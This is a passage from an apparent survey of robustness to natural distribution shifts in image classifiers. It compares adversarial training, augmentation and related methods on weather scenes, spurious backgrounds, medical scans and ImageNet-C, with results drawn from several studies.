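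Robustness gains can be much smaller in real weather than on synthetic corruptions. Yang and colleagues applied S&D to networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and tested them on synthetic corruptions of the Cityscapes dataset and on ACDC, which contains scenes photographed in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored the networks by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Across the six networks tested on both, S&D added an average of 4.1 points on the synthetic corruptions but only 0.9 points on ACDC. One network accounts for most of the average gain on ACDC, and two of the six did slightly worse there with S&D. The network with the largest synthetic gain, 6.3 points, lost 0.2 points on ACDC.

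### When the background changes

A natural shift can also break a correlation between an object and its surroundings, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Mazda Moayeri, Kiarash Banihashem and Soheil Feizi reported in 2022 that adversarial training can increase a classifier's reliance on such correlations.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, ask when this happens. Their data model has a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it in a share ζ of the training data. Each feature equals one of two average values, depending on the class, plus Gaussian noise. They consider a linear classifier trained on clean data, an attacker that shifts every example against that classifier, and a second classifier trained on the shifted data. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the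 label in half of the examples.

Suppose the core feature averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, while the spurious feature averages 1 and −1, with equal noise. An l_inf change of 0.5 shrinks these averages to ±1.5 and ±0.5. The core signal goes from twice to three times as strong as the spurious one, so a classifier trained against this change tends to rely more on the core feature. If the spurious feature starts out stronger, the same change favours it instead. An l_2 change moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier, so it most weakens the feature the classifier already relies on most.

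In the full analysis, when the correlation was strong, training against l_inf perturbations reduced robustness to the shift if the spurious feature was clearer and improved it if the core feature was clearer. When the correlation was moderate, it improved robustness in a broad range of cases. Training against l_2 perturbations brought no consistent improvement. Experiments with step-by-step adversarial training gave the same pattern, but only for linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data. How clear "bird" is compared with "water" is hard to measure in real photographs, so practitioners can't yet use the result to determine which case applies.

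Adding copies with swapped backgrounds attacks the problem directly, but someone has to know that the background is the misleading clue.

### Medical images

Hospitals use different scanners and settings, so medical classifiers routinely face natural shifts in their images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five datasets of small medical images and tested them on MedMNIST-C, which applies noise, blur, contrast changes and similar corruptions. They used an l_inf radius of 4/255 for adversarial training. The table gives results for two of the datasets, as percentage accuracy averaged equally over classes.

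| Dataset | Standard, clean | l_inf training, clean | Standard, corrupted | l_inf training, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 88.55 | 76.08 | 24.89 | 45.78 |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | 82.90 | 72.60 | 27.72 | 60.90 |

Norm-ball training did better under corruption on four of the five datasets, all but the pneumonia chest X-rays. It lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points. The corruption gains are much larger than those on CIFAR-100-C or ImageNet-C, perhaps because the standard networks depended heavily on faint patterns that corruptions erase.

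A second experiment supports this explanation. Mouton and colleagues picked a random target class for each training image, changed the image by at most 4/255 so that a trained network classified it as that class, and relabelled it to match. To a specialist, the images look unchanged and the labels look wrong, so only the faint patterns match the new labels. A new network trained on these images scored 59% on ordinary tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, so the patterns carry real information about the disease or tissue. On the corrupted test sets, networks trained this way did only slightly better than chance, except on pneumonia.

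Mouton and colleagues did not include a network trained with augmentation, and they acknowledge that augmentation might narrow the gap. They also did not test images from another hospital.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combine the two kinds of perturbation set. Their method, RTDA, minimises

loss(f(x + δ), y) + λ × JSD( f(x), f(T(x)), f(x + δ) ),

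where δ is the change found by PGD, T is an augmentation and JSD is AugMix's consistency penalty. An earlier method, RobustAugMix, differs only in computing the first loss on the clean image. The tests cover chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. The natural change is a shift in contrast, and the score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

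On X-rays, RTDA was the only method with a good Brier score on both clean and high-contrast images and high accuracy under attack. Plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 points better against strong attacks but did badly when the contrast changed. On mammograms, RTDA resisted attacks best over most of the range of attack strengths and was second on high-contrast images to training on contrast changes alone. On ultrasound, RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with about 30% for RobustAugMix, but it lost some clean accuracy and handled the contrast shift less well than AugMix.

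The augmentation methods, including RTDA, trained networks on the same contrast shifts used in the test. The results therefore show that one network can learn to resist both an attack and a known shift, but they do not show that it will stay accurate on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

### Model size, data and current methods

Robustness to natural changes depends on more than the choice of perturbation set. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 networks on six groups of tests, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. When they fitted the effects of model size and training data together, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 12.5-point lower failure rate, and a tenfold increase in training images with a rate only 0.5 points lower. The fit cannot cleanly separate these effects, because model size and the number of training images are correlated in the sample (0.59) and the networks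 also differ in design and training.

Data quality also seems to matter. The largest DINOv2 network, trained without labels on 142 million selected images, had the lowest average failure rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP networks trained on about 155 times as many web images had slightly higher failure rates. This is compatible with Taori and colleagues' finding about larger and more varied datasets, since a larger dataset is not necessarily more varied in useful ways.

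Current methods for handling corruptions increasingly change the training process itself. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, find that AugMix and Mixup stabilise a network's deeper layers but leave its first layers about as sensitive to corruptions as before. In standard training, the first layers' responses to clean and corrupted images are most similar early on, then grow less similar. One remedy is to freeze these layers early in training. Another is to reset them to saved early weights later in training and then update them slowly. Without AugMix or Mixup, freezing raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%. With a stronger training recipe, resetting reached 46.5%.

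Modern designs and recipes make a larger difference. In *Suppress and Diversify*, training a ResNet-50 with stronger augmentation and better optimisation than the standard recipe lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 66.5 and raised its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7%. ConvNeXt-Base, a larger and newer network with a modern recipe, had an mCE of 53.6. Adding S&D lowered this to 50.7 but reduced clean accuracy from 84.0% to 82.9%.
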